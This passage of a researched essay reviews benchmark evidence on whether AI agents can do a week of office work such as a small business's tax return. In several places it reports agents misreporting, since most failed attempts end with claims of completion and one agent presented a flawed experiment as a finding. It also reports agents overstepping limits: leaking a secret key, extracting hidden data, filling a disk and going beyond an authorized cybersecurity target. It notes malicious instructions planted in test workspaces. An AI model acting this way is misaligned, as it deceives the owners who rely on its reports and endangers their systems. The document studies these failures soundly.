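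The test has 52 main tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The agent receives a short brief and the files to edit. It can take screenshots, click, type, scroll and switch tabs, but it gets no text from inside the document and can't open the file any other way. Most tasks allow 120 turns, and the agent can combine several actions in one turn. A simple example would be filling in the missing June total in a spreadsheet and saving it. A program then checks the saved file item by item, including whether the other cells are unchanged.

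GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98%, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 97%. The scores include partial credit, so a 98% average doesn't mean 98% of the files were flawless. Most of the lost points came from two tasks that required following a drawn line. On the other 50 tasks, Opus 5.5 lost no points and the other three models scored at least 99.5%. Artificial Analysis made tasks harder until a model failed, removed shortcuts and enlarged the parts that agents had got wrong, but none of this produced fair tasks that could separate the top models on browser use.

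Artificial Analysis examined the errors of seven models, and five of them lost no points to mistakes in clicking, typing or saving. One of the five was Claude Haiku 5.5, from Anthropic's line of smaller models, so this skill is no longer limited to the most expensive systems. Misreading the screen accounted for 48% to 100% of the points each of the seven models lost.

The agents' own reports were little help in finding the errors. In 349 of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent ended by reporting the work as done without mentioning any limitations. The prompt had told the agents to finish once they believed the work was complete, and an agent that misreads a 3 as an 8 can't report an error it hasn't detected. A business owner reading the closing message still can't tell which files to check.

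Running the task again is of limited help, because two attempts can agree and both be wrong. In the four models for which Artificial Analysis gives figures, between 29% and 54% of the losses were on items that the model got wrong on every attempt. These repeated failures also complicate any extrapolation from short tasks to long ones. A better check is to compare the result with a separate record. If the agent reads a $380 invoice as $330, the bank statement will still show a payment of $380.

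### When code can replace the screen

Artificial Analysis also ran the office tasks without a browser. The agents received the same briefs and files but worked by writing and running code. The top models scored two to three points higher, even though some briefs named actions in the Office interface, such as cutting with Ctrl+X. The scores probably rose because code reads numbers directly from the file, so the agent can't misread blurred digits.

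The code runs were also cheaper. The average cost of an attempt fell from 17 cents in the browser to about 9 cents with code for GPT-6.1 Terra, and from $2.90 to $0.94 for Claude Opus 5.5.

The cost difference was larger on longer work. Artificial Analysis built 25 banking tasks with a median of ten source files each and limits of 350 to 900 turns. On these, using code cost about 90% less than using the browser for GPT-6 Luna and about 80% less for Terra, compared with about 50% less for Terra on the short tasks. If the gap keeps growing with length, agents doing a week of work would be much cheaper to run if they avoided the screen wherever possible.

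In Patel's tax job, the agent can often work without using the screen. A script can open the owner's spreadsheets and saved PDF invoices. Once the bank transactions are in a file too, the agent can match 300 receipts against them without looking at screenshots, so how well it clicks hardly matters for this part of the work.

Only a small part of the work may still require the screen, but the agent can't skip it. Some suppliers' portals have no API, and an old accounting program may keep its records in a format that no other program can read. If the only copy of an invoice is in one of these, the agent has to use the screen or ask the owner to fetch it.

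Websites can also block agents. In the audit by Dong and colleagues, an agent was looking for a restaurant when its search engine returned an error and then showed it a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. The researchers reasonably counted this as a fault in the test. In a small business, though, a similar block could stop an agent from getting an invoice, and better control of the mouse wouldn't help. Access depends on permissions, saved logins and each site's policies, so AI labs can't remove all of this obstacle themselves.

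### From minutes to a week

A week-long task takes a person about 1,300 times as long as the median OSWorld task, but it doesn't require proportionally more skill with the mouse and keyboard. An agent that can download the first invoice can download the three-hundredth, because the clicks are the same. High scores on short tasks are therefore good evidence that the best agents can operate common software well enough for a week's work. On this point, Douglas's view that using a computer isn't fundamentally different from writing software has held up better than Patel's.

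Small reading errors add up over a week, though. Suppose an agent reads 300 amounts off the screen and gets each one right 99.5% of the time, independently of the others. It will make 1.5 mistakes on average, and its chance of making none is about 22%. At 99.9% accuracy, that chance rises to 74%. A competent manager also mistypes a figure occasionally, so a few mistakes needn't disqualify the agent by Patel's standard. But something in the process has to catch them, and the agents in the office study seldom flagged their own.

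The short tests also leave out most of what makes the tax job long, such as noticing gaps in the records and coping with late invoices. An Excel task comes with its files and instructions. An agent could score 100% on such tasks and still lose track of which receipts it had already counted. Difficulties of that kind are now the main reason to expect a long wait before agents can complete the tax return, since using the mouse is no longer much of an obstacle.

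## Can agents finish work that takes hours?

The best agents now have little trouble filling in a spreadsheet or downloading an invoice. But a week of office work consists of many such tasks that depend on one another, and short tests can't show whether an agent keeps them consistent for hours. XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong, designed *OSWorld 2.0* to test this. Its tasks take a person a median of 1.6 hours, about 48 times as long as those in the original OSWorld. At the launch in June 2026, the best model completed about a fifth of them. By September, the leading models completed roughly 30–45%, depending on who ran the test and which version they used.

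### 108 connected tasks

Each of the 108 tasks starts with a user's request and ends with a finished product, such as a submitted visa application, an edited video or an updated purchase order. About 70% of them take a skilled person more than an hour. The designers left out tasks that were long only because they repeated one small job or strung unrelated jobs together. About two-thirds of the tasks require the agent to carry information between at least two programs or websites.

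Real websites change and block automated visitors, so the team runs 31 websites on its own servers, including imitations of Gmail, Slack, an online bank and an expense system. The team filled them with invented users' records, and made the names, dates and amounts in the emails match those in the bank records unless a task requires a conflict.

Two features make the tasks more like real office work. In ten tasks, a new email or chat message arrives while the agent is working and changes what it should do. In six, the agent needs a fact that only the user knows. It can ask a simulated user, played by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answers only from the facts the designers gave it. Both features are fairly rare, so an agent that failed all of these tasks could still complete 85% of the set.

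When the agent stops or reaches its limit, usually 500 steps, a program compares the final state of the computer with a list of checkpoints, about 27 per task. An AI judge handles questions that a program can't settle, such as whether an email suits its recipient. These questions make up 11.5% of the total score. Before accepting a task, the team had two people complete it and several agents attempt it, partly to look for ways to earn credit without doing the work.

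The human times are approximate. A small group of trained annotators wrote about 90% of the tasks after learning the software from tutorials and manuals. Annotators also timed the tasks. A professional who does the same job every week might need less than 1.6 hours.

### One expense claim

The instruction for the expense claim, which the tracking site Steel.dev reproduces, is only a request for help submitting a claim in a system called ExpenseFlow. The agent has to work out the rest. It has to match receipts to bank charges, find the employee's details in an old report, take the account codes and upload rules from the employer's guide, and pick out the right amount on receipts cluttered with other information. When the new email changes the claim, the agent has to recheck what it has already entered. It should also ask the user about the inconsistency in the records before submitting.

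The agents read the account-code rules, compared the bank charges and submitted the report, but the submitted claims could still contain wrong entries or lack some of the supporting documents. Claude Opus 4.7 transferred most of the evidence to the long form but got details of the daily travel allowance and the attachments wrong.

The researchers blame the agents' record-keeping. An agent often kept its findings only in its condensed reasoning and had lost the exact figures by the time it reached the last page of the form. Patel's tax job would require the same searching and matching for a year of purchases, so an agent with this weakness would have many more chances to lose a figure.

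### The launch results

The team gave every model up to 500 steps per task. These are the results for five of the models at their highest reasoning settings:

| Model | Binary completion | Partial score | Cost per task | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72.40 | 103 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $33.60 | 161 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $25.50 | 95 |
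| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22.30 | 253 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2.40 | 327 |

The first three models could send several actions in one step, which is partly why they needed fewer steps. The two Opus models differ by two or three tasks, which could easily be chance.

An attempt by Opus 4.8 cost about $72, and only one in five succeeded, so each completed task cost about $350. A completed task cost just under $200 with GPT-5.5. The user would also have to check which attempts had succeeded. At these prices, delegating an hour and a half of office work to an agent made little sense for most businesses, even if they could tolerate the errors.

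Raising the step limit helped only up to a point. Snorkel AI, a company that supplied data for the project, publishes *OSWorld 2.0* results for three limits. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% of the tasks whether it had 150, 300 or 500 steps. It used 95 on average, so it usually stopped well before the limit. Opus 4.7, restricted to one action per step, rose from 4.6% to 13.0% when the limit went from 150 to 300 steps, but another 200 steps added less than a percentage point. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) shows a similar pattern for its own model, Navigator n2, whose partial score rose from 45.5% to 62.0% and then only to 65.2%.

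### Longer tasks, fewer completions

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in the comparison completed more than 10% of tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed any longer task. The agents still earned substantial partial scores on long tasks, so they did some of the work without finishing it.

A week of work is about 15 times as long as a 163-minute task, so the zero success rate is very discouraging. But it comes from only a few tasks, since the whole set has 108, and a model with a true success rate of 5% could easily fail all of those few. The evidence that success declines as tasks get longer is stronger than the evidence for the exact length at which it reaches zero.

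A task's length also explains only part of its difficulty. The researchers called a task hard for agents if five models averaged a partial score below 30% on it. By that standard, 76% of the tasks that take a person more than two hours were hard, but so were 44% of those that take less than half an hour. The models averaged above 70% on only 11% of the short tasks.

Some of these short tasks are difficult for reasons that matter little to an accountant. In a hotel booking task, for example, an advertisement drifts around the screen and covers the page. A person can easily close it, but the agent chooses where to click from a still image and misses because the advertisement has moved. Only six tasks have this kind of problem, but 30 involve editing images, video, sound or three-dimensional models. An agent could be poor at all of these and still be good at taxes, so the overall completion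 rate is only a rough guide to how well it would do a particular office job.

### Lost instructions, missed messages and guesses

Clicking in the wrong place and writing bad code caused only a minority of failures. Agents can also fail by missing changes to their instructions. In a purchase-order task, a manager posts the budget rules and the approved supplier in a team chat. While the agent is filling in the order, a message makes an exception for one item, and a later message raises the hardware budget and changes the supplier. An agent that read the chat only at the start will produce a neat order that follows outdated rules.

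The two leading models failed this task in different ways. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed one person's approval of a purchase. These errors fit how the models generally worked. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and APIs, while Opus 4.7 split its effort about equally between those and the screen. Neither approach prevented the agent from missing a change in the instructions.

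In another task, the agent has to complete nine questionnaires to apply for a visa document. The financial certificate on file shows $12,000, but the programme costs $18,000, so the agent should stop and ask for more evidence. Some weaker models submitted the incomplete application anyway. Opus 4.7 had a partial score of 52% on the six tasks that require asking the user a question, compared with 43% for GPT-5.5, but six tasks are too few to establish a difference.

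In other cases, an agent forgot a required file format or naming rule from the original instructions. Agents also submitted work without comparing it with the request, and sometimes noticed a problem but did not fix it.

The researchers divided the agents' attempts into stretches of five steps and labelled each by its main activity. Agents were mainly reading the screen in 15.5% of stretches, working out how the software behaves in 13.8%, and checking results in 9.8%. Recovering from mistakes and repairing them together made up less than 7% for every model. The researchers expect more checking and repair to bring large gains, but they haven't tested this. Repair may be rare partly because agents don't notice their mistakes. In the office-software tests by Artificial Analysis, agents also usually reported flawed work as complete.

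The researchers also checked whether particular kinds of difficulty caused the failures. For three models, they recorded whether the agent reached the difficult part of a task and whether it then got past that part. They concluded that agents are weakest at finding information the instruction leaves out, keeping track of many items, settling conflicts between sources and adapting to changes. Preparing a small business's tax return involves all four.

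The partial scores support this ranking only weakly. Opus 4.7 scored about 44% on tasks that require visual precision or media editing, and 45% or 46% on tasks that change midway. The case studies are more convincing because they show that the agent had the right information and then failed to use it. They also favour Erdil in his argument with Patel. An agent can handle the booking, the receipt and the form separately and still submit a claim in which their details don't match.

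A better harness may fix some of these weaknesses. In OpenAI's programming tool Codex, GPT-6 Astra can keep notes when its working memory fills up, and it can search the earlier material for anything missing from the notes. OpenAI also says that Astra takes in new requirements without dropping the original request, and asks the user when the answer could change the outcome. These are almost exactly the abilities that agents lacked in June, but OpenAI gives no figures for how much each one helps.

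An agent can also do damage while completing a task, and the test reports these side effects separately from the score. One agent uploaded a secret access key along with a software project. Another saw that the computer had 398 megabytes free, downloaded 372 megabytes of audio, and filled the disk. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 also bypassed the visible interface on about a third of the tasks, and extracted hidden data from an application on about 14%. A business owner who gives an agent access to the company's bank account would want to know about this behavior, even if the agent did the assigned work correctly.

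Newer models may be more careful. OpenAI tested several models on computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, without the extra protections in its products. GPT-6 Astra's failure rate was 2.4%, compared with 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1.

### How a high partial score can hide unfinished work

Sites that report these results emphasise different scores. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, charts the share of tasks that models fully complete. Steel.dev ranks models by partial score because it separates them better. The difference matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to delegate a job.

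Suppose a task has 27 checkpoints, and an agent passes each one 95% of the time, independently of the others. Its partial score will average 95%, but it will complete the task by passing all 27 only about 25% of the time (0.95²⁷). To complete half of such tasks, it would have to pass each checkpoint 97.5% of the time, and to complete 90%, it would have to pass each one 99.6% of the time.

Real checkpoints aren't independent. If the agent misses the message about the new supplier, it will probably get the supplier, the price and the total wrong together. Tasks also differ in difficulty, so an agent may pass every checkpoint on a web form and almost none on an engineering drawing. Both effects concentrate the failures in fewer tasks, so the agent completes more tasks than it would if the checkpoints were independent.

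The launch results show how strong this concentration is. If Opus 4.8 had passed each checkpoint independently with a probability of 54.8%, it would have completed about one task in 11 million, but it completed one in five. Those completed tasks account for 20.6 points of its overall partial score of 54.8%, so it averaged only about 43% on the rest.

The two measures can rank agents differently. Among the results that developers reported publicly and Steel.dev collected, Simular's agent Sai has a partial score of 73.0% and completed 28.3% of the tasks. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 has a lower partial score, 66.9%, but completed 32.0%. A user might prefer Sai for a good first draft but Muse Spark for a job they want to hand over. Sai cost $15.70 per task, or about $56 per completed task. If Simular's figures are right, that is less than a sixth of what Opus 4.8 cost at the launch.

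Binary completion can also be too strict, because some of the checkpoints would matter little to an employer.

### Results since June

In September 2026, OpenAI reported a partial score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra. The equivalent June figure is 54.8%, not 20.6%, and even that isn't strictly comparable, because OpenAI used an August version of the test and only the tasks that work without internet access. On the same subset, OpenAI reported 70.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

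OpenAI doesn't report what share of the tasks Astra fully completed, and the partial score isn't enough to calculate it. Sai completed 28% of the tasks with a partial score of 73%, while Claude Fable 5 completed 36% with almost the same partial score on a different version of the test. Astra's completion rate may be near that range. In OpenAI's simulation, Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

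Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the clearest pass-or-fail results for September's models. Averaged over five runs, Fable 5.1 completed 41.7% of the tasks and scored 77.9% with partial credit. It might have done slightly better without its safeguards, because it received zero on any task where they intervened. Anthropic used the August tasks with later repairs, including some it had proposed to the test's designers, and it warns against comparing the results with those from earlier versions of the test.

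Claude Opus 5 shows how much these details matter. Its results vary widely with the version and the tester:

| Result for Claude Opus 5 | Binary completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Snorkel AI's board, lower entry at maximum effort | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Snorkel AI's board, higher entry at maximum effort | 44.3% | 77.7% |
| Anthropic, August tasks with repairs | 39.6% | 75.4% |
| Anthropic's earlier figure, as listed by Yutori | not listed | 70.6% |
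| Offline subset, as listed by OpenAI | not listed | 70.2% |

Snorkel AI's leaderboard lists the same model at the same setting twice, with scores 13 points apart and no explanation. That gap is larger than most differences between the leading models, so a claim that one of them is the best at long computer tasks means little unless they were all tested on the same version of the test.

The repairs may have made the scores more accurate, since an agent shouldn't lose points for a fault in a task, but they make progress harder to estimate. Between Anthropic's two evaluations, Opus 5's partial score rose by 4.8 points and Fable 5's by 6.8, although neither model had changed. Some of the apparent improvement since June therefore comes from the repairs. The rest is probably real, because even the lower of Opus 5's two maximum-effort results on Snorkel AI's board is about 11 points above the best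 launch result, which also came from a model at maximum effort.

Steel.dev lists a partial score of 69.2% on *OSWorld 2.0* for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and notes that Google reported the best of three runs on the offline subset. Neither Steel.dev's list in late November nor Snorkel AI's in early December includes results for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.2. The closest evidence for two of these models comes from Agents' Last Exam, a separate test of professional work. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page lists pass rates on version 1.1 of that test of 47.5% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 46.9% for Fable 5.2. Agents can do much of the work in that test through code, and only about a third of the public tasks in its original version relied mainly on graphical software.

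The later results also lack a breakdown by task length, which would matter most for forecasting a week of work. About 30% of the tasks take a person an hour or less. Even if Fable 5.1 completed all of those, it must also have completed some longer tasks to reach 41.7% overall. Those longer tasks make up at least 11% of the whole set, or about one in six of the tasks that take more than an hour. The true share is probably higher, because the model is unlikely to have completed every short task. The same calculation gives no minimum for tasks longer than the median of 1.6 hours, so it is unclear whether the September models could complete any of the tasks over 163 minutes.

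## Can agents carry a whole project?

The tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* typically take a person an hour or two. Patel's tax return takes about a week, and most of it consists of smaller jobs that depend on one another. In late 2026, several research groups tested agents on whole projects of this kind. The agents completed many of the parts but rarely produced a result that a client or employer would accept without corrections. The best model completed about 70% of simulated nine-hour workdays, which is the most encouraging evidence so far.

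### Thirty-two everyday projects

*HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) tested whether agents could complete everyday projects with no further help from a person. The 32 projects, which came from people with varied backgrounds, take place in a simulated world of 70 web applications and 194 services that keep track of what the agent has changed. The agent can also run code. A project can take thousands of steps, well beyond the usual limit in *OSWorld 2.0*.

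Later subtasks depend on decisions the agent made, figures it calculated or files it created in earlier ones. At the end, programs check the state of the applications, and graders compare the files with written criteria. Each project has 195 criteria on average.

The best model fully completed 31.5% of the subtasks with a minimal harness and 38.5% with a fuller one. No combination of model and harness finished a single project.

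The zero is unsurprising given those subtask rates. If each project had five subtasks and an agent had an independent 38.5% chance of completing each one, it would finish fewer than one project in a hundred, and probably none of the 32. To finish half of such projects, it would have to complete 87% of the subtasks. The standard is also strict, because a competent person might miss one of 195 criteria and the client might not mind.

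The results also bear on Bricken's argument that automating taxes mainly required connecting the agent to the user's accounts and giving it a memory system. In Chua's test, the agent already had access to the applications, and a fuller harness raised the completion rate by only seven percentage points. A harness built for tax work might help more, but the general-purpose ones eliminated only a small share of the failures.

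### The same subtask, alone and inside a project

Agents could do badly on long projects because the individual parts are hard, or because working on a long project makes every part harder. To separate these explanations, Chua also tested agents on some of the subtasks in isolation, using the same scoring criteria. The agents did substantially worse on the same subtasks within complete projects, so the difficulty of the subtasks can't be the whole explanation.

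The tax job shows how this could happen. Suppose the subtask is to sort the year's software purchases into business and private ones. In a separate test, the agent would receive a correct list of purchases and the owner's rules. In the full job, it has to use a list it compiled a thousand steps earlier, which may lack two invoices and count another twice. It read the owner's rules in an email at about the same time and may have lost the details since. To catch the errors in the list, the agent would need to check each piece of work before building on it. It would also need a better memory to retain the rules.

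Multiplying success rates from separate tests therefore tends to overstate an agent's chance of finishing a project. For example, the 70% chance of getting all seven of Patel's parts right was based on a 95% success rate on each. If that rate fell to 85% within the full job, the chance would be only 32%.

Agents also score lower when they have to find the relevant materials among irrelevant ones, even when the task stays the same. Many tests give the agent the materials it needs. For example, GDPval, a set of professional tasks, includes one in which an account manager has to prepare a quote for a client, and the pricing spreadsheet comes with the request (Epoch AI, *What do economic value benchmarks tell us*). An employee would usually have to find the right spreadsheet among many others. *WorkWorlds* (2026) built a simulated company before writing the tasks, and used it to measure the effect.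 Agents met 76.7% of the criteria when given materials that experts had put together for each task, and 68.0% when given everything the employee could see.

### Eleven professional projects

The projects in *DeliverBench* are closer to a week of office work. Lawyers, investment bankers and other professionals supplied records of real projects that had lasted weeks to months on the calendar, though they may have taken much less working time. The 11 projects have about 14 subtasks each and include a refinancing, an audit, a set of legal contracts and the design of a home interior.

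The agent keeps the same workspace throughout and builds on its own earlier files. Nobody corrects those files between subtasks, so a mistake in the third can affect the fourth. New documents or client comments arrive between 2 and 15 times per project. Simulated clients respond to what the agent has sent them, using facts that the experts specified.

In the refinancing, for example, the agent examines the company's finances, uses the findings to propose loan terms, and puts those terms into a financial model for the lenders. If the client then corrects a payment amount, the agent has to update the schedule the model uses for its calculations, not just list the correction among its changes. A late invoice in the tax job would require the same kind of update.

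Seven combinations of model and harness attempted the projects. Claude Opus 5 did best, averaging 65.0 out of 100 for the final package, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 63.7. A package needed 75 points to pass, so even the best average was 10 points short, though some individual packages may have passed. Subtasks had a pass mark of 90. Opus 5 passed half of the subtasks, and no other system passed more than 36%.

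All seven systems scored 11 to 19 points lower on the final package than on the subtasks. This is weaker evidence than Chua's comparison that length hurts performance, because the final package also had to meet new criteria, such as agreement between files. The errors themselves are more informative, and someone who read each document alone might not notice them. In one package, the closing memo and the task list gave different reasons for the project's delay. In another, the agent had replaced a design decision but left the old one marked as active.

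The scores seem reasonably reliable. When experts graded GPT-5.6 Sol's final files on three of the projects, they agreed with the test's evaluator on 93% of 478 decisions. But Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced the models tested, so the scores probably understate what the best agents could do in December.

### Finding the work, and a full day of it

In most tests, the agent receives an explicit task. A manager preparing a tax return also has to notice work that nobody has assigned, such as a supplier's question buried in an email thread. *AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026) tests this skill in a simulated company. The agent reads an employee's email, chats, calendar and files, lists what the employee still has to do, and then tries to do it. The 120 tasks cover 44 employees and six months of company history.

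The test scores agents on what they changed, regardless of what they report. An email counts only if it reached the right people. A task in a business system, such as the finance software, counts only if every relevant record is correct and no unrelated record has changed. The test gives partial credit for some other tasks, mostly ones involving documents.

The researchers ran each of 17 models three times in the same harness. Average scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.70 out of 1. Weak models mostly failed to find the work. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, missed 60 of the 120 tasks. Models in the middle found most of the tasks but often stopped before carrying them out. The strongest models mainly failed while doing the work, most often in the business systems.

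This is fairly good news for the tax job, since the best models no longer lose most of their credit by overlooking requests. But the test is easier than the tax job in two ways. Every request in the test is recorded somewhere in the workspace, and the agent gets credit for finding the task if it cites that record, but no such record exists for a missing phone bill. The agent also starts each task in a fresh session, so Chen and colleagues didn't test whether it could keep a week's work consistent.

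ORGWorld, another simulated company, tests agents over nine-hour workdays in which their responsibilities change and they must follow company rules. According to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon completed 55.4%. Thirteen of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%.

If Fable 5.2 had the same, independent chance of completing each day's work, it would complete five days in a row about 16% of the time. To have an even chance, it would need a daily success rate of about 87%. If each day's work built on the last, the actual weekly rate could be lower because Monday's mistakes would carry over to Tuesday, or higher if the agent found and fixed them.

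A simulated nine-hour day may also contain much less than nine hours of skilled work, since some of it may be spent waiting. The simulated colleagues follow prewritten behaviour scripts, as *CoworkerBench* (2026), another test set in a simulated organisation, points out. Even so, a 70% success rate on whole workdays is hard to reconcile with a forecast that agents are decades away from completing a week of routine office work.

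### Would an employer accept the result?

Epoch AI tested agents on its own employees' work and judged the results as it would judge a colleague's. In an October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports, building interactive data tools, studying AI data centres and planning research (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background information as a new employee would get, and one attempt per task with no human help.

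*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scored models' work against a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% meant that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. The paper adds that Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of this work if a person had submitted it.

They also warn against reading 65% as nearly two-thirds of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their word allowance so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Similarly, an agent doing taxes could miss a supplier's invoices in its email search and conclude that the supplier hadn't charged anything that year,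 leaving no visible gap in the return.

In November, Epoch repeated the test with six newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard, not even the two in the title, which lead Epoch's general index of AI capability.

Epoch's averages may understate progress. Hong and colleagues removed a chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on its first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks once models can do them well, the average could stay at 65% while agents do more of the job. Much of the remaining work also requires taste or research judgment, which matter less in preparing a tax return.

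Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, from February, describes an earlier test on a more ordinary office chore. Researcher Anson Ho asked the browser agent ChatGPT Atlas to copy an article from Google Docs to Substack and the Epoch website. It transferred part of the text to Substack but got the footnotes badly wrong. Ho gave a 10% chance that an agent could do the whole job by the end of 2026, and 50% by mid-2028. Patel expected an agent to manage an entire tax return at about that later date, so people who work with these agents can disagree widely even about short tasks. Ho made the forecast before most of the year's improvement in computer use.

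The Remote Labor Index measures how often an agent completes a freelance project well enough that a client would pay for the result. HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* reports that the best score in mid-2026 was 4.17%, from Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Cowork product. A researcher quoted there gives the example of an attractive window design with the wrong dimensions, which no client would buy. That model is several releases old, so its score is weak evidence about December's agents. The score does show that an agent may finish very few usable projects even when it can do parts of most of them.

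### Scores on single tasks

Agents do much better on tests made up of separate tasks. Agents' Last Exam uses expert-designed professional tasks with verifiable results. AutomationBench, from the software company Zapier, covers workflows across several business applications. *ShellBench* (2026) gives the agent an everyday task and a workspace with a median of 188 files. *EverydayBench* (2026) tests agents on live websites. The table gives the best score each source reports.

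| Test | Best score | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 59.3% | GPT-6 Astra |
| AutomationBench | 41.4% | GPT-6 Astra |
| *ShellBench* | 62.5% | GPT-6 Astra |
| *EverydayBench* | 54.55% | best of 23 configurations |

The first two figures come from OpenAI's September announcement. GPT-6.2 Astra's lower score on version 1.1 of Agents' Last Exam doesn't show a decline, because the test had changed.

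Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* ranks agents only by the share of tasks they fully complete. Scores have risen quickly. Astra more than doubled the 18.1% that OpenAI lists for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's Fable models gained less, from 17.4% for Fable 5 to 31.4% for Fable 5.1. If agents fail at whole projects mainly because they fail at the parts, gains of this size could soon let them finish their first projects.

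As in the office-software tests, agents often give no warning when they fail. In Zapier's analysis of earlier models, Claude Opus reported the task as done in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Gemini in 91%. In a project, the agent would then go on to the next subtask, leaving a wrong record uncorrected.

### How much of the tax job do these tests cover?

These scores are averages over many kinds of work and none is specific to taxes, but they are still more informative about Patel's job than a test of tax calculation would be. An agent that fills in Form 1040, the US individual income tax return, from a folder of complete and correct documents has done only the sixth of the seven parts of Patel's job. It hasn't had to find a receipt, notice a gap or write to a supplier.

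The search for receipts resembles some of the tasks in *ShellBench*, which are based on more than 10 million anonymised interactions with agents. *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) mentions reconciling expenses and replying to long email threads. The workspaces contain receipts, PDFs and outdated records, much as a small business's files would. Some also contain malicious instructions, which the agent should ignore. Agents failed at least one safety check in 15.7% of all attempts. That rate covers 12 models of varying quality, but it would worry an owner whose agent reads email from strangers and can log in to the company's bank.

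Deciding which purchases count as business expenses depends partly on evidence. In *EverydayBench*, the best agents lost points most often for claiming more than the web page they cited supported. A tax agent making the same mistake might cite a restaurant receipt as proof of a business dinner, though the receipt shows only the date and the amount.

Recent models are better able to consult the owner. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra can ask a question in Codex and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. If no answer comes, it makes a sensible assumption about minor points and waits for an answer on important ones. That would suit an owner who checks messages once a day, because the agent could sort the purchases it understands while it waits to hear about the laptop.

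These tests cover chasing invoices least. *SentinelBench* (2026), a test of agents that monitor something over a long period, observes that other tests generally run in one stretch with little or no waiting. An agent could do well on them without having to remember on Friday what it asked a supplier on Monday. The harness can store the reminder, but the agent still has to recognise that the supplier has sent the wrong month's invoice and ask again.

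### Agents that run for days

Agents have already worked for days at a time outside formal tests, at least on software. In *Vibe Check*, Parrott and Shipper (2026) describe Claude Fable 5.1 running for days on coding challenges when they and their colleagues at the media company Every tried it. This shows that the model and its harness can work that long, but not how long a person would have taken to do the same work.

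Long runs are also easier in programming because a programmer, human or AI, can run the software after each change and see whether something has broken. A missing receipt produces no error message, so an agent that works on the tax return for two days could drift further from a correct result without noticing.

Games are another example of long work with clear feedback. Mantell and Stewart report on a test in which models play the strategy game *Slay the Spire* through the screen, for long stretches and without help. In six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. GPT-6 Astra won 98% at that level but only 17% at the hardest, where top players win an estimated 85%. A long series of steps evidently isn't enough by itself to make agents fail. But the game shows the player most of what matters at each turn, whereas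 someone preparing a tax return has to piece that information together from scattered records and keep it up to date.

### What simulated projects leave out

Real people are less predictable than simulated ones. *CoworkerBench* compares the controls that tests place on simulated people, such as when they can act, what they know and what they must do. These controls make a test fairer because every agent faces similar behaviour, but they don't measure how realistic that behaviour is. A real supplier might ignore three emails, send an invoice addressed to the wrong company, or refuse to give documents to an unfamiliar AI agent. The manager could telephone someone who knows the business, but an agent with only an email account might have to ask the owner to call.

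Simulations also tend to give agents more access than they would have at work. Chen and colleagues authorised every change in advance. A small business's bank may send a login code to the owner's phone, and the owner may want to approve emails and file moves before the agent carries them out. Each approval reduces the risk of damage but takes some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

How much access an owner can safely give an agent depends on what it does when it gets stuck. OpenAI tested this with difficult or impossible cybersecurity tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Although bookkeeping is very different work, an agent doing it faces a similar choice when a supplier's website rejects its login and it finds another way in. If the improvement carries over to office work, owners could reasonably give newer agents more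 access than they would have given agents from mid-2026.

Liability gives owners another reason to be cautious. A mistake in a simulated project only lowers the agent's score, but a mistake on a real tax return could leave the owner with a bill for unpaid tax, interest and penalties. In the United States, taxpayers are generally responsible for what is on their returns even if someone else prepared them. Many owners would therefore want to check the agent's work before the return goes to the IRS. They would still save most of the week if they could do that in an hour because the agent had linked every figure to a receipt and listed its doubtful decisions, but they would save much less if they had to search the inbox again for anything it missed.

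## Why long tasks are hard to train

An agent that seldom finishes long projects might improve by practising on them. In his June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel doubted that this would work quickly, because long attempts are slow, rewards are rare and recorded computer work is scarce. Researchers have since run into all three problems and reduced them enough to make progress on tasks that take a person an hour or two, but their agents still practise on tasks far shorter than a week of work.

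### Attempt, reward, adjustment

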